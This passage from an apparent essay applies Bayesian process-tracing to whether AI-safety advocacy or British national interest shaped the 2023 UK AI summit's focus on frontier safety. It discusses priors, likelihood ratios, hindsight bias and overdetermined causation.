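Even the first estimate is far from proof. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, the unit used for sound. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and they would want roughly 30, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, before calling evidence decisive. A ratio of 1.5 is under 2 decibels, less than the roughly 3 decibels people need to notice a change in sound.

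The result also depends on the reader's prior. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) cites statisticians who advise presenting results from several priors. A reader who began with 25% confidence in safety influence would end at 57% on the first estimate, or 33% after accepting the niche argument. One who began at 75% would end at 92% or 82%.

### What moves the numbers

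The 15% estimate depends partly on how one counts the alternative agendas. If the government had four equally likely kinds of agenda to choose from, the starting probability of frontier safety would be 25%. If AI in science, shared computing power and assurance count separately, there are seven kinds, and the starting probability is 14%. Nobody has a correct list, and the options were not equally likely.

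How believable the 40% is also depends on what "motives alone" means. The figure is easier to believe if the public warnings of spring 2023 still appeared in the newspapers and only the private pressure on ministers was missing, because without those warnings frontier safety would have been of little use to a summit's host. But the warnings were a large part of safety influence, so a scenario that keeps them removes only part of the cause in question.

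The niche argument lets the national-interest explanation account for more of the agenda, but it also changes the explanation. TASO warns that the more a researcher modifies an explanation to accommodate evidence that doesn't fit, the more important it is to test the new version on something else. Otherwise the researcher can explain away one anomaly after another. The obvious test is whether other governments that wanted prestige also looked for unclaimed subjects, and the later summit hosts mostly did not.

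Fairfield and Charman add that anyone who thinks of a new hypothesis should start again and assign fresh priors. If the national-interest explanation keeps half the prior probability, split equally between a version with the niche argument and one without, the probability of safety influence is 69%, between the original 80% and 60%.

Hindsight tends to inflate both figures, because knowing that Britain chose frontier safety and that AISI later became influential makes the choice look more natural than it did at the time. If hindsight adds 15 points to each figure, the lower one doubles but the higher one rises by only a quarter, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. The motives therefore look more sufficient than they were. One remedy is to ask what a well-informed observer who had read the white paper at the end of March 2023 would have predicted as the subject of a British summit. Growth or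 regulation would have been a reasonable guess, and a 40% chance of frontier safety would have seemed high.

The first three rows of the table assume that Britain would hold a summit. Safety influence may have made that more likely too, since ministers had let the 2018 proposal drop. If the national-interest motives alone gave a 50% chance of a summit of any kind, and safety influence raised it to 80%, the chance of a summit on frontier safety is 7.5% without the influence (15% of 50%) and 48% with it (60% of 80%), a ratio of 6.4. Even with the niche argument, the ratio is 2.4. If Sunak would have held an AI summit regardless of what anyone told him, the original ratios apply.

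All these calculations use one piece of evidence, the choice of subject. A researcher could add others, such as the argument from timing, but would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* relies on a Politico article for the May meeting, so the two count as one source. A researcher who used the record of later hosts to arrive at the 15% also cannot use it again to support that result.

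Some scholars doubt that such calculations are worth doing. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defend them in *Understanding Bayesianism*, but Bennett conceded in 2015 that the probabilities in social science are often subjective guesses. Here the calculations are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two people arguing about whether Britain acted from self-interest may agree about nearly all the evidence and differ only over whether the first figure should be 15% or 40%.

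### When several causes would each have been enough

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes and any one of them would have been enough. For example, two neighbours see smoke and each telephones the fire brigade, which would have sent an engine for either call. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have changed without it. Neither call passes this test, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody called the fire brigade.

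Something similar may have happened in 2023. Perhaps what the executives told Sunak frightened him enough that he would have held a safety summit however much it hurt him politically, and he was also ambitious enough to have held one without being frightened. Removing either cause would then have changed nothing, though both influenced him. Safety influence and national interest could therefore each have been a real cause of the agenda even if the difference in percentage points is small.

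A spare cause would have been enough to produce the outcome but played no part in it, like the second neighbour's call if she had reached for the telephone and heard the siren already coming. The niche argument may have been a spare cause of the choice of safety in June. It might have led ministers to choose safety if nobody had pressed the subject on them, which would justify the 40%. But the published documents show officials using the argument only in September, to narrow an agenda they already had. If it was a spare cause, the national-interest motives could have produced a frontier-safety summit without being the actual reason for this one.

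The same possibility applies to the executives. If Sunak's staff had settled on a safety summit before 24 May, as two people told TIME, what the executives said that day came too late to cause that decision. The public warnings of March and April could still have caused it.

Wang draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that causes affect how and when something happens, as well as whether it does. If two people report a fire, the second caller may give the brigade a better address, so that the engine arrives sooner. Similarly, even if Britain would eventually have held a summit on frontier safety for its own reasons, the advocates may have brought it forward to November 2023 and put loss of control on the programme.
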